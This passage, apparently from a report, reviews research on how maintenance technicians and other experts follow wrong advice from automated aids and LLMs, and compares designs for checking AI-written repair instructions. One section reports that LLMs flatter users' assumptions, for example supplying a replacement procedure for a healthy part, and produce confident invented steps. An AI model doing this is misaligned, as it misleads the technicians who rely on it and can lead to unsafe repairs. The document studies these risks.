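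The score can even rank people in the wrong order. Suppose a third technician catches 9 of the 10 wrong instructions but also rejects 12 of the right ones. She is correct only 87 times, the lowest score of the three, but she accepts only one wrong instruction. Each needless rejection takes time, and a technician who rejects a right instruction may replace it with a worse method. Whether her caution is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong step could do.

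A more accurate aid raises the score further. If only one instruction in 100 were wrong and the first technician kept the same habits, he would be correct about 97 per cent of the time but would still catch only 40 per cent of errors. His employer might conclude that his checking had improved.

The share of errors caught is also hard to estimate, because errors are rare. If one instruction in 100 contains an error, a company would have to review 1,000 instructions in detail to find ten errors, and it would need someone who could recognise each one. If staff had caught four of those ten, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 12 and 74 per cent.

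Generated text adds another difficulty because an instruction can be partly right. A technician who corrected the order of the AI-generated antenna steps but overlooked the missing master switch would have neither accepted nor rejected the instruction. For text like this, it makes more sense to count the errors and how many the technician catches.

### Pathologists and a ticking clock

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an automation bias rate of 7 per cent among pathology experts. This rate is not directly comparable with the 43 per cent figure for aided students in the first Berlin experiment, because the two measure different things.

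Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 experts, most of them with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first worked alone, then estimated the same images at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25 per cent, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of the 560 decisions with AI, an expert who had been right alone was wrong after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI system.

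That is 7 per cent of all decisions, including the many in which the AI system was right and so could not have misled anyone. In the invented example, the technician carries out 6 wrong instructions out of 100. If he would have got all six right without the advice, his rate on this measure is 6 per cent, even though he follows 60 per cent of the wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies found rates of 6 to 11 per cent. A maintenance company should not take such figures to mean that staff catch more than 90 per cent of errors.

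The 7 per cent may also include reversals that the 38 experts would have made without AI, since people do not give the same estimate every time. The study could not measure this because it had no group that repeated the task without AI.

As in Berlin, the aid helped on average, reducing the experts' typical error from about 14 percentage points to about 12. But in the 67 cases where an expert crossed the threshold to agree with the AI system, the change corrected 29 mistakes and created 38.

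Half of the estimates had a ten-second countdown. Parasuraman and Manzey's account would suggest more automation bias under time pressure, because people have less attention left for checking. Experts gave up the same number of correct judgements with and without the countdown, 19 out of 280 in each condition. But the resulting errors were larger with the countdown, averaging 28 percentage points from the true value instead of 19, and the experts moved further towards the AI system's estimate. The difference in error size is suggestive at best, because there were only 19 cases in each condition and they varied widely.

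Other studies that Rosbach and colleagues cite also disagree. One found that people relied more on automation when time was short, and another found that they relied less on it. The kind of pressure may matter. A countdown on each image is artificial, and the researchers point out that real pathologists feel pressure from the number of cases waiting. A technician with an aircraft due out at six faces similar pressure. He can save time on any check, and the longest ones are the most tempting to skip.

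Experience offered some protection, as experts with more years in the field moved less towards the AI system's estimate, and so, marginally, did those who had been more confident when working alone. Experts who were more confident while using the AI system relied on it more. An experienced person who ignores the aid also loses its correct advice, so relying less is not always better.

Experts in this study could compromise between their own estimate and the AI system's, and on average they gave the two nearly equal weight. This is reasonable for a percentage, but it applies poorly to repair instructions. If a technician correctly remembers a torque of 160 inch-pounds and the tablet shows 225, splitting the difference at 192 would still make the fastener too tight.

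### Why generated text may be harder to reject

The aid in Berlin displayed a short diagnosis and the one for pathologists displayed a number, whereas an LLM writes paragraphs. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that this makes overreliance more likely and harder to detect. Overreliance here means accepting wrong output or delegating decisions that people should not delegate.

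A reader who can't verify a claim looks for other signs of reliability, such as confident wording, tidy structure and citations. An LLM produces all of these whether or not the content is correct. In one court case, lawyers submitted a brief with six citations to cases that did not exist. In a numbered list of repair steps, an invented step has the same format and tone as the steps copied from the manual, so the technician can't tell from the writing which step needs checking.

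LLMs also tend to agree with their users. A technician who types "the transducer has failed, how do I replace it?" may receive a clear replacement procedure even if the transducer is healthy. Because the answer supports what he already believed, he has less reason to question it. Current models could warn him by expressing doubt, but according to Ibrahim and colleagues, they do not do this reliably.

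The paper argues for further research and does not test these effects experimentally. It does count overreliance incidents in a public database of 1,339 harms and near-harms involving AI. Reports involving overreliance rose between 2015 and 2025, but so did reports of every kind, and overreliance's share of the total stayed fairly steady. Three LLMs classified the incidents, and one of the researchers checked some of the classifications. The database contains only incidents that someone noticed and reported, so a company can't use it to work out how often people follow wrong advice.

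AI systems' uneven ability also makes it harder to know what to check. People naturally assume that someone who can solve hard problems can also do easy ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., February 2026) describes the performance of leading AI systems as "jagged". The systems answered expert-level questions in mathematics and science but had trouble with some simpler tasks, such as reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long pieces of work. Newer models may do better, but a technician who has watched an assistant explain an obscure electrical fault could easily trust it to put simple steps in the right order, such as removing the antenna before the cable.

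If an LLM has no good answer, giving none would often be safer. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared wrong advice with missing advice in another simulation of process control, after a period in which the aid had worked correctly. Wrong advice reduced people's accuracy much more than missing advice did. When advice is missing, people at least know they have to work out the problem themselves. This makes the results of the flowchart tests by Gil de Avalle and colleagues more worrying, because the LLMs often named a real but unjustified step when they should have abstained.

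### Does doing more make an aid more dangerous?

An AI assistant that finds a manual page leaves more work to the technician than one that writes the whole repair. Some experiments suggest that people follow the second kind more blindly. Manzey and colleagues describe a study in which pilots flew a simulator in icing conditions. One aid told them where the ice was, and another also told them what to do. Pilots did worse with wrong information from either aid than with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The aid that recommended actions harmed their performance more. A study of military-style command decisions had a similar result.

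In the first Berlin experiment, students followed a wrong diagnosis about as often whether the aid only gave the diagnosis, also listed the steps to take, or carried them out. Users of the most automated version did accept diagnoses faster, in 21 seconds on average instead of 28, and they skipped more of the difficult checks. In an earlier study with nearly the same task, however, users of the most automated aid spent more time on checks. That aid waited for a fixed period before it acted, so users gained nothing by confirming quickly. The time people save by agreeing may matter as much as the aid's level of automation.

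When the Berlin students returned to working without an aid, those who had used the most automated version had become slightly worse at keeping the system stable by hand, while users of the other two versions had improved with practice. The first group did not get worse at diagnosing faults. This gives some support to the worry that planners who only review drafts will forget how to write them, but it also suggests that people keep the skills they still use while checking.

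### How repair work differs

The Berlin participants were students who worked with the aid for a few hours. The studies of pilots and pathologists make it likely that experienced professionals are vulnerable too, but each group followed wrong advice at a different rate. Even in closely related Berlin experiments, the share of participants who followed it ranged from under 5 per cent to 75 per cent, so none of these percentages can predict how often aircraft mechanics would do so.

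Some differences probably make repair work safer. A technician has the equipment in front of him and may notice that a part does not fit, whereas the students had only a screen. He also signs for the job, often under his own certificate, while a student who followed the wrong diagnosis lost nothing.

Errors may also be much rarer in maintenance than in the laboratory. The aid in Berlin failed once in about 20 diagnoses, and the pathologists' AI system made noticeable errors on roughly half of the images. A good maintenance assistant might be wrong once in several hundred answers. The experiments don't show whether people who have gone months without seeing an error would still catch one.

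Checking was also far easier in the laboratory than it is in maintenance. The students could check most diagnoses with two to four clicks, and the readings came from the system rather than the aid. A technician may have to read several pages of a manual. If the AI assistant has retrieved the page for the wrong engine, as in the fuel pump example, even a technician with no automation bias can read it with full attention and still overtighten the bolts.

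## What is known about maintenance technicians

No published experiment appears to have given working technicians AI-generated repair steps that were deliberately wrong. An airline or software supplier may have run one privately, but no public figure exists for the share of wrong steps that aircraft mechanics, nuclear plant mechanics or wind technicians would catch.

Three studies come fairly close to testing how maintenance technicians handle wrong advice. *Trust in AI in Commercial Aviation Maintenance* (Miller, Holley and colleagues, 2026) surveyed maintenance staff about AI but gave them no task. The FAA, with Boeing and United Airlines, had technicians do a real job using an augmented-reality headset, which overlays images on the wearer's view, but measured only their opinions of the headset. *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency* (Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe, 2021) deliberately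 gave participants wrong maintenance advice, but they were students.

| Study | Participants | Task | Deliberately wrong advice | Best used as evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 102 people in aviation maintenance, about a third of them technicians | None | None | What staff say about AI |
| FAA | Four technicians who knew the job | Lubricating Boeing 777 landing gear | None reported | Whether technicians find the headset usable |
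| Rajabiyazdi and colleagues | 24 chemical engineering students | Judging the condition of hydraulic parts on a screen | 8 of 48 estimates | Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice |

### Trust without a task

Miller and colleagues ran their survey online from June 2025 to February 2026. Their examples of AI were engine diagnostics, aircraft inspection, predictive maintenance and work management, so most respondents were probably not thinking of an LLM that writes repair steps.

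Miller and colleagues report that 37 per cent of respondents trusted AI to assist with maintenance tasks, 42 per cent were neutral and 21 per cent did not trust it. They also report that 72 per cent believed AI could make accurate and timely decisions. The gap arises partly from how they count middle answers. The 72 per cent includes 52 per cent who were only "somewhat" confident, while 21 per cent were very or extremely confident. They report that 67 per cent were confident in AI's safety and reliability, but this falls to 28 per cent without the "somewhat" answers. When they write that 70 per cent do not trust AI to make decisions, however, they count neutral answers against AI, and only 36 per cent disagreed with letting an AI agent decide alone.

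Of the 102 respondents, 91 said it was very or extremely important to be able to override an AI system and stay involved. Thirty would trust an AI agent to decide without them, so at least 19 people gave both answers. The two answers are compatible, because someone can want an override but rarely expect to use it. This might well be true of a planner who signs AI-drafted work packages without reading them.

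Miller and colleagues treat low trust as a problem for the industry to fix, mainly through training and AI that explains its decisions. More trust would help if technicians are ignoring good advice, but would do harm if they already check too little. The survey can't determine which is true, because the Berlin experiments showed that people's stated trust poorly predicts how much they check.

### Instructions in a headset

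The Boeing 777 job was to lubricate the main landing gear and the mechanism that moves it. It takes about four hours and involves more than 160 fittings on each side and several types of lubricant. The headset showed a three-dimensional model of the gear instead of a long written list, and colours on the model marked the status of the fittings.

The technicians were generally positive, and one called the headset "an enhancement to paper". They also said it was tight, felt heavier after a while and might hide tripping hazards. The FAA measured usability, comfort and workplace safety, but not how many fittings the technicians missed or greased wrongly. It planned a second phase with Boeing to compare the headset with traditional instructions.

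The instructions were not AI-generated, but the job shows how a better display could affect checking. Colours help a technician see what is left to do on a long, repetitive task. If the model lacked one fitting, however, the technician could finish every fitting on the display and reasonably believe the job was complete. A four-hour job with 160 fittings would be good for testing for such omissions, because an inspector could count the dry fittings afterwards.

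### Wrong advice about a hydraulic system

Rajabiyazdi and colleagues told their students to imagine that a company had hired them as consultants. An aid estimated whether a valve, pump or cooler was working normally, had a minor fault or had failed. To check the estimate, the students read five sensor values from graphs, used a table to find how likely each value made each condition, and averaged the likelihoods for each condition. The condition with the highest average was the right answer.

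The aid was wrong in 8 of the 48 cases, because it used the wrong sensor data or weighted the data wrongly. In a quarter of the cases, the students saw only the estimate and the evidence. In the others, they also saw the aid's reasoning, shown as a chart of how much each sensor value had counted, a set of if-then rules, or both.

Seeing the reasoning did not significantly improve the students' ability to reject wrong estimates, and it made no clear difference to their overall accuracy, trust, workload or speed. The odds of rejecting a wrong estimate were 1.3 to 1.4 times as high with the reasoning on screen, but each student saw only two wrong estimates per type of display, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Even this study gives no catch rate, because Rajabiyazdi and colleagues do not report what share of the wrong estimates the students rejected.

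The result is awkward for the 80 per cent of survey respondents who said it was very or extremely important to understand how AI systems make decisions. An explanation helps only if it exposes the mistake, and in the fuel pump example, a truthful explanation that cited page 412 would not reveal that the page was for another engine.

Research on AI repair advice often grades the advice without studying the people who receive it. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026) warns that convincing but incorrect guidance may lead to unsafe actions, and cites earlier work that stresses correct terminology, complete steps and proper order. The AI-generated antenna instructions would score poorly on completeness and order, but an airline could not learn from that score whether its technicians would notice the missing master switch.

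### Why technicians work without the manual

Much more research covers the opposite problem, technicians who do not follow the written procedure or never open it. *Procedural Noncompliance in Aviation Maintenance* (Key, Schroeder and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 200 publications on the subject for the FAA. Most departures from procedure are unintentional, such as forgetting a step or doing a familiar task without paying attention. Researchers estimate that 16 to 34 per cent are deliberate. An AI assistant might remind a technician of a forgotten step, but it is less likely to persuade one who thinks the step is pointless.

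In a survey from 2000 that Key and colleagues cite, about 40 per cent of technicians said they did not often refer to the procedures, and another third said they did so only occasionally. Seventeen per cent said the documentation misled them often or very often. This fits poorly with the later survey in which airline staff rated their manuals as accurate, although accurate manuals can still mislead if they are badly written.

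Lack of time is a large part of why maintenance staff do not always follow procedures. In two surveys, 75 to 80 per cent of them believed they could not finish a job on time if they followed every procedure. Workers sometimes follow every procedure to put pressure on management, as an alternative to striking. This would not work if normal schedules allowed time for the full procedure.

Technicians also complain about the text. Only 18 per cent of those questioned agreed that the manual describes the easiest way to do a job, and 13 per cent agreed that it "understands" how they do maintenance. According to Key and colleagues, the people who write procedures may not know the working environment and often have no time to test a draft with users. A separate FAA study, using accident reports from 2005 to 2015, identified three main concerns: the validity and availability of procedures, the difficulty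 of the task, and the social norms of the organisation.

Those norms can make reading the manual embarrassing, because some technicians see it as a sign that a colleague lacks skill or confidence. Shortcuts spread from one team member to another, and managers tend to overlook them as long as nothing goes wrong. The review describes technicians as strongly committed to safety, but they treat procedures as guidance and trust their own judgement about which steps matter. Group norms, competing demands and the safety climate predict departures from procedures better than personality and attitude do.

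Several of these surveys are more than 20 years old, and the review is mainly about aviation. Its percentages may not apply to mechanics at a nuclear plant, who mark each step as they complete it, or to wind technicians, who have to carry the instructions up a tower.

### What an AI assistant would replace

A technician who avoids the manual because it is slow to use and hard to read has good reason to like a tool that returns five short steps in seconds, and is unlikely to check those steps against the manual. The habits that lead technicians to skip procedures could therefore also lead them to accept AI-generated ones too easily.

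Whether this makes repairs less safe depends on what the technician would otherwise have done. Suppose, for illustration, that technicians make an error in 0.5 per cent of tasks when they read the manual, 3 per cent when they work from memory and 1 per cent when they follow an AI assistant. A complete switch to the assistant would cut the error rate from 1.5 to 1 per cent at a company where technicians did 40 per cent of tasks from memory and the rest from the manual, but would raise it from 0.75 to 1 per cent at a company where they did only 10 per cent from memory. With these numbers, the assistant reduces errors only if technicians had been doing more than 20 per cent of tasks from memory. Nobody has published the real rates, and a developer who compares the assistant only with working from memory may make it look safer than it is.

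It is just as plausible that technicians will use the assistant too little. Those who dislike turning to the manual for help may feel the same about a tablet, and those who have learned to treat procedures as guidance may treat a correct AI-generated warning the same way. One person can easily make both mistakes on the same job. He might accept a torque value from the assistant because he can't remember it, then skip the test at the end because he has never seen it fail.

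If a technician copies a wrong answer from the assistant into his black book of private notes, he may keep using it after the supplier has corrected the software.

### How far expertise protects

Physical feedback from the equipment and the memory of earlier jobs probably both protect an experienced technician, but only against some errors.

Feedback seems to matter a great deal for learning when to trust an LLM. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which people adjusted their trust to the LLM's real ability when they received feedback on the right answers, but did not significantly adjust it without feedback. If technicians behave the same way, they should learn quickly from repair work about errors such as a wrong wrench size or steps in an impossible order.

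Other errors, such as the A320's cross-wired connectors or an overtightened bolt, may give no such signal. A technician who judges the assistant by how the equipment behaves would learn how often it makes obvious mistakes, and might wrongly assume that its torque values are equally reliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* raises the similar possibility that people who come to trust an LLM through repeated use may become more susceptible to isolated errors.

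Technicians can catch some of the errors that the equipment does not reveal by relying on memory. They already use it to fill gaps in the manual. Ha and Islam describe how technicians estimate the sizes of bolts and screws from experience and choose hand tools by their own judgement. Someone who has often fitted the fuel pump on variant B would probably question an instruction to tighten it to 225 inch-pounds. But a technician who mostly works on variant A would remember 225 as the normal value, so the error would look correct to him. Memory is no help on a job he has never done, and Key and colleagues note that memory lapses are the most common form of maintenance error.

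Relying on expertise also requires enough experts. Miller and colleagues report that many of the most experienced technicians and managers are retiring, and that Boeing expects the shortage of technicians to last another 20 years. New staff have fewer past repairs to compare with an AI-generated instruction. They may also not yet know how a part should feel when it goes in correctly, and so may miss a physical warning that something is wrong.

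Key and colleagues cite an estimate that technicians acquire about 90 per cent of their critical skills on the job, often by following an experienced mechanic without a fixed plan. An AI assistant could improve this training if experienced staff recorded what they know before they left and somebody checked the record. But it could also replace the conversation in which a mechanic explains why the power must be off before anyone touches an antenna. A trainee who learns only the steps can do the job, but is less likely to notice when one is missing.

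The people who gain most from an AI assistant may therefore be the ones least able to correct it. The study of pathologists offers some indirect support, since those with fewer years in the field moved further towards the AI system's estimates. To test whether this is true in a hangar, researchers would have to give new and experienced technicians the same wrong instructions, including both errors that become apparent from the equipment and errors that do not.

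### Why incident records may miss the cause

Accident and incident records are poorly suited to finding harm from AI-generated instructions. Ibrahim and colleagues sorted their AI incidents by whether people had relied too much on the system, which does not show how many involved maintenance. Aviation databases classify events mainly by what went wrong in the work, so a label such as "installation error" does not show where the technician got the wrong step. Researchers who analysed 3,783 maintenance reports to a US safety reporting system attributed 91 per cent to human error, most often in inspection or installation.

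An accident database can give a single label to a crash that had several causes. In 2011 a helicopter crashed near Las Vegas, killing five people. Maintenance staff had not followed the guidance on reusing a self-locking nut, a safety pin was missing or badly fitted, and the inspection after the work was inadequate. US investigators also cited fatigue, work scheduling and a lack of detail in the documentation. Their database nevertheless lists the crash as a "maintenance failure", because a technician made the original mistake.

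Boeing's Maintenance Error Decision Aid, a form used in about 80 per cent of maintenance investigations, focuses more on what happened than on why. The version that Key and colleagues describe dates from 2016, before LLMs could write usable repair steps, so it is unlikely to prompt an investigator to ask about LLM-written steps.

If a technician overtightened the fuel pump bolts because of a generated answer, an investigator who compared the work with the manual would find that he had not followed the procedure, and might record that finding. Unless someone had kept the exchange on the tablet, a technician who had done exactly what the generated answer said would be counted among those who ignore instructions.

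## Checks before an instruction reaches the technician

A technician who sees only a plausible torque value on a tablet has little chance of noticing that it is wrong, so it is better to catch the error earlier. Developers can restrict what the AI system may write, or let it write and have software or an engineer check the result. Their systems range from search tools that only open a manual page to ones that draft whole instructions. Systems that write more can help with more jobs, but their output needs more checking.

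### Finding the approved page

The most restricted kind of AI system finds a page in the approved manual and leaves the reading to the technician. The technician describes the job, the software ranks the manual's tasks by how well they match, and the technician opens one. Jo's *A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search* (2026), which Ha and colleagues cite, describes a system of this kind for aircraft maintenance, repair and overhaul (MRO).

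A search tool only retrieves existing pages, so it can't leave the master switch out of the antenna procedure or change the order of the steps. It can retrieve the wrong page, though, and in the Cessna 172 test, a tool that opened only its top result would have done so nearly a third of the time.

Showing several pages reduces the misses and gives the technician a choice, which can expose an error. In the fuel pump example, the list might contain both pages about the mounting bolts, and a technician who saw 225 inch-pounds on one and 160 on the other would have reason to ask why they differ. A technician given a single AI-written answer wouldn't see the conflict. A developer could also have the technician enter the aircraft's serial number first, so that the software removes pages that don't apply. That works only if the software still has each page's effectivity.

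A search tool can't find an answer that the manual doesn't contain, so Ha and Islam added a separate table of wrench sizes to their engine assistant.

### Copying without rewriting

A technician may want only one value or sentence from a long manual page. In *SEBRAG*, Signé, Belkacem and colleagues (2025) argue that every answer about aircraft maintenance should come directly and exclusively from the certified manual. They tried to provide short answers without letting the LLM write them. Two of the four researchers work at Airbus Protect.

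In one system, software finds five relevant passages and numbers every word in them. The LLM then names a passage and gives the numbers of the first and last words to copy, and the software extracts that text. For example, one question asks what the WT9 Dynamic, a light aircraft, is used for. The LLM should choose words 149 to 153 of the first passage, which read "sporting, recreation and tourist flying". The LLM can give the wrong numbers, but it can't add a gasket that the manual doesn't mention, because it never writes the words that the technician reads.

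To see how often that happens, the researchers gave two LLMs a piece of text and asked them to find it in the passages. The table shows how often the models selected exactly that text.

| LLM | Words not numbered | Words numbered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3% | 59% |
| A version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1 | 6% | 76% |

Numbering the words helped a lot, but even the better model got the boundaries wrong about a quarter of the time. This task was easier than answering a question, because the model was given the words to find. A copied passage that began one sentence too late could leave out the instruction to switch off the power, even though every word on the screen came from the source.

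Signé and colleagues then tested the method on 100 questions about the WT9 Dynamic's maintenance manual. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the questions, and the researchers checked them by hand. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how closely its words matched a reference passage from the manual. Llama scored 0.48 when it wrote freely and 0.38 when it copied, even though this measure should have favoured copying. The reasoning version scored 0.31 when it wrote freely and 0.37 when it copied, a difference that could be due to chance.

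Finding the right passage mattered more than whether the model wrote its answer or copied it. When the researchers made sure the five passages included the answer, Llama's score rose to 0.69 when it wrote and 0.57 when it copied. ModernBERT, a much smaller model that can only mark a stretch of text, did about as well as Llama did when copying, scoring 0.38 under normal retrieval and 0.56 when the passages were sure to include the answer. A company that wants only exact quotations may not need an LLM to select them.

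The main argument for copying from the source is that it prevents made-up content. Copying raised Llama's score on an automatic measure of consistency with the source from 0.84 to 0.94, and the reasoning version's from 0.79 to 0.93. Scores on a second measure, in which another LLM judged each claim, fell slightly with copying when the right passage was available, but that fall deserves little weight.

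That judge was unreliable. On one question, both models answered correctly in every setup, but it marked three of the six answers as invented. A sentence copied from the manual can't contradict it, so having maintenance experts count the wrong or incomplete answers would be more useful than either score.

With this method, the LLM must choose words from the five passages even if none of them contains the answer. Signé and colleagues want to add a "no answer" response and to let the LLM combine extracts from several passages. Without the second change, the system could not assemble instructions for a job like the A320 anti-skid repair from their many sources. In the fuel pump example, the system would accurately copy "225 inch-pounds" from the page for the wrong engine.

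### Checking the finished text with software

Software can check an LLM's free-text instructions before anyone sees them. *SafeLLM* (Walker, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early version of this for offshore wind farms. The Teesside wind farm in England has had up to 500 alarms in 24 hours, and many wind farm alarms are false or trivial. In the proposed system, an LLM would read a sequence of alarms and recommend a repair, with two filters meant to catch bad recommendations.

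The safety filter compares each recommendation with a dictionary of unsafe sentences. It converts both into embeddings and measures the distance between them. If a recommendation comes too close to an unsafe sentence, the software alerts the maintenance manager, and confirmed cases go into the dictionary. The distance is

W(p, q) = ∫ |P − Q|

where P and Q are the cumulative distributions of the values p and q being compared. If the software applies this directly to the numbers in an embedding, as the paper's description suggests, it ignores their order. The embeddings (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) would then be at distance zero, although the position of each number is part of what gives an embedding its meaning. Cosine similarity, the more usual measure, does take order into account and would rate the two as very different. Walker and colleagues used it for comparison.

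A dictionary of unsafe sentences is also poor at catching the errors that matter most in repair work. The filter won't flag "Tighten the bolts to 225 inch-pounds" when it is given for the wrong engine, because the sentence doesn't resemble a dangerous one and is correct for the other of the two engines. The filter also can't detect a missing warning, because it only compares sentences that are present.

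The other filter sends the LLM the same question several times and flags answers that differ from the rest. In the paper's illustration, nine of ten sentences agree and the software rejects the tenth. This can catch a random invention, but Walker and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier method of this type fails if every answer contains the same error. If the retriever supplied page 412 each time, the LLM would always give 225 inch-pounds, and the software would flag none of the answers.

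Walker and colleagues had little real data because wind companies keep their maintenance records confidential and the notes can be as terse as "WTG1A HV MAINTENANCE". The researchers therefore had ChatGPT-4 write both the safe and the unsafe sentences, and nobody independently verified its labels. Such a test can show whether the distance measure is feasible, but not how many dangerous repair steps it would stop.

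In a later study with more real records, *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework*, Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to label 16,316 records from 280 onshore turbines. The LLM did not write instructions, but the study tested another tempting check, the model's own confidence. The software accepted a proposed label only if the LLM reported high confidence and did not request human review.

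In an assessment of 800 records against their source text, 94.8 per cent of the system codes, which identify the part of the turbine involved, were approved. For failure modes, which describe what went wrong, 77.5 per cent of the outcomes, including those the workflow left unresolved, were approved. Confidence therefore seems a weak filter for diagnosis, on which a repair instruction depends.

Another approach is to compare the LLM's conclusions with evidence instead of looking for suspicious wording. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (2026) describes software that assembles the evidence by fixed rules, adds structured knowledge about failures, and suppresses conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. In the developers' own assessment, the design worked reliably with incomplete data in maintenance systems already in use. On the fuel pump job,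 such a rule could stop the wrong torque, provided the evidence included the engine variant.

### Drafting from engineering records

Software can also settle the facts before the LLM writes anything. D'Souza, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Assembly Instruction Generation from CAD Models Using Grounded Large Language Models*, did this for factory assembly manuals. Their system starts from a product's CAD model, the computer model that engineers create when they design it, and works as follows:

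1. Software records the parts, materials, quantities and torques, and which part must go on before which.
2. It works out the order of assembly by a fixed method.
3. An LLM writes one sentence for each step, using only the data for that step.
4. Software rules and a second LLM request flag possible problems.
5. A person edits the text, changes the order if necessary and resolves the flags. The system will not export the manual until then.

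The software orders the parts with Kahn's algorithm, which repeatedly picks a part that doesn't have to wait for any other remaining part and puts it next in the sequence. If several parts could come next, the software marks the order as ambiguous for the reviewer. If the records put A before B and also B before A, it reports the contradiction.

Having software set the order of the steps, with the LLM only wording them, could have prevented the worst faults in the AI-generated antenna instructions. If an engineer had recorded that the power goes off first and that the antenna comes away before its cable, the LLM could not have changed that order. It would also have been less likely to skip the master switch, because the software requests a sentence for every step. However, somebody would have had to enter those facts correctly, and for an old aircraft that could be a large job.

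D'Souza and colleagues ran the system on one product, an assembly of a motor, a bracket and four bolts. The software used a stored description instead of reading a CAD file. The manual put the parts in the right order and gave the correct bolt torque, 2.5 newton metres. This shows that the stages work together, but a single run on a built-in example gives no error rate.

Even this small test produced a false warning. A rule that checks part names for electrical words matched "motor" in "motor bracket" and produced a warning to disconnect the power before fitting the bracket. The warning is harmless by itself, but a reviewer who dismisses many like it may dismiss a real one. The rule would also miss any electrical part whose name contains none of the words it checks for.

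Another rule flags any bolt without a torque value. It doesn't check whether the value is right, so if someone had recorded 225 inch-pounds for variant B, the system would print that number. The second LLM request checks for problems such as missing safety information and inconsistent quantities, but it goes to the same family of models that wrote the text, which may miss the same problems.

The export lock ensures that someone has dealt with the flags, but reviewers may not have read the sentences without flags. The researchers did not measure how many errors reviewers catch. They suggest that the same approach would suit service procedures. Repairs add complications, however, because a CAD model describes the product as designed, and a technician may find it worn, modified or damaged.

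### Judging damage that the manual does not cover

Gas turbine workshops regularly face damage that no written rule covers. *Scalable and Data-Driven Decision Support in the Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul Process* (2026) describes a system that Zhu, Ebel and colleagues built with a turbine manufacturer for these cases. The paper's software references date from May 2022, so the system is probably older than the publication year suggests.

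When a used part such as a blade arrives, the workshop inspects it and looks up the damage in a repair manual. If the manual has no rule for it, an engineer decides from experience. The company records these decisions and updates the manual every year or two. The new system converts the existing rules into software and, for damage they don't cover, predicts what an engineer would decide. It uses a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of simple tests, partly because engineers can follow how it reaches a prediction.

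The system suggests using the part as it is, reworking it or scrapping it. A suggestion that is too lenient could eventually wreck a turbine, so the system chooses the most serious option whose probability exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 30 per cent and a part has a 40 per cent probability of "use as is", 22 per cent of "rework" and 38 per cent of "scrap", the system suggests scrapping it, even though "use as is" is the most likely answer.

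On the manufacturer's data, this rule reduced the share of overly lenient suggestions from 8.0 to 5.0 per cent. Overall accuracy, measured by a score that combines missed and false cases, fell by only half a point to 88.5 per cent.

The 5 per cent figure understates the risk because it is a share of all suggestions. A suggestion can't be too lenient if the part is fit for use, and about half of the parts in the training cases were. If the test cases had the same mix, the system was too lenient with about one in ten of the parts that needed rework or scrapping.

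Engineers told the researchers they wanted suggestions, not automatic decisions, so an engineer has the final say. Zhu and colleagues did not report how often engineers caught the lenient suggestions. The system learns from engineers' corrections, but it might also learn from mistakes they approve, a risk D'Souza and colleagues raise about learning from reviewers' edits.

Unlike a search tool, this system can help when the manual does not cover the damage. But it bases its advice on past decisions, and a rare type of damage may have few precedents. The engineer has to judge those cases with the least support from either the manual or the model.

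### What time savings leave out

Companies already have AI tools for this work. Textron Aviation has an assistant, HRD Aero has a document tool, Boeing has a product called TechOps AI Agent, and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California has an AI document search. A company considering such a tool should ask what a person checks before anyone acts on its output, and who measured any saving the supplier advertises. An unaudited figure for time saved may be accurate, but it doesn't show how many errors were caught.

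The two can even move in opposite directions. The time that an AI system saves on each draft is roughly

S = W − (R + p × F)

where W is the time to write the instruction by hand, R is the time to review the draft, p is the share of drafts that the reviewer corrects and F is the time each correction takes. Suppose a planner needs 120 minutes to write a work package, reviews an AI draft in 45 minutes, and corrects 30 per cent of drafts at 60 minutes each. The system saves 57 minutes per package. If the planner only skims each draft for 5 minutes and therefore corrects just 10 per cent, the saving rises to 109 minutes. The company's figures improve because two-thirds of the faulty drafts now get through.

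Some newer products divide the work among several AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks partly on their own. *Transforming Aircraft MRO with Agentic AI and Context Engineering* describes an aircraft repair system that detects damage, chooses a repair and verifies compliance, among other tasks. The agents share one up-to-date record of the aircraft's condition, the documents and the decisions so far. This saves staff from passing information between tools, but it makes the checks less independent. If the shared record lists the wrong engine variant, the agents that choose and verify the repair will both rely on that mistake.

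### What confinement prevents

The table compares the main designs on four kinds of error or gap. Its entries are judgements based on how the systems work, because no study has tested them side by side.

| Problem | Opens approved pages | Copies passages | Writes, then software checks | Drafts, then an engineer releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented step | Prevented | Prevented | Sometimes caught | Caught if the engineer compares the draft with its source |
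| Page for the wrong variant | Possible | Possible | Possible, unless the software knows the variant | Caught if the engineer checks effectivity |
| Missing warning | Possible if the procedure continues on another page | Possible if the copied text starts late or ends early | Often missed | Caught if the engineer reads the full procedure |
| Manual has no answer | No help | No help, and may copy something irrelevant | Can suggest an answer without an approved source | Engineer can assess a suggestion and seek approval |

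Restricting the AI system to approved text prevents it from inventing steps and makes little extra work for the technician, who only has to read the manual. There is rarely a good reason to let an LLM choose the words for a torque value or a safety warning. However, the system can still copy text for the wrong variant, which is the only error in the fuel pump example. A company could adopt a copying tool because it "cannot hallucinate" and then check its answers less than it should.

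Confining the tool also makes it less useful on jobs that need several documents or an engineering judgement. Technicians may then turn to a general chatbot that has no restrictions. A company can reduce that temptation by giving them quick access to an engineer when the search finds nothing.

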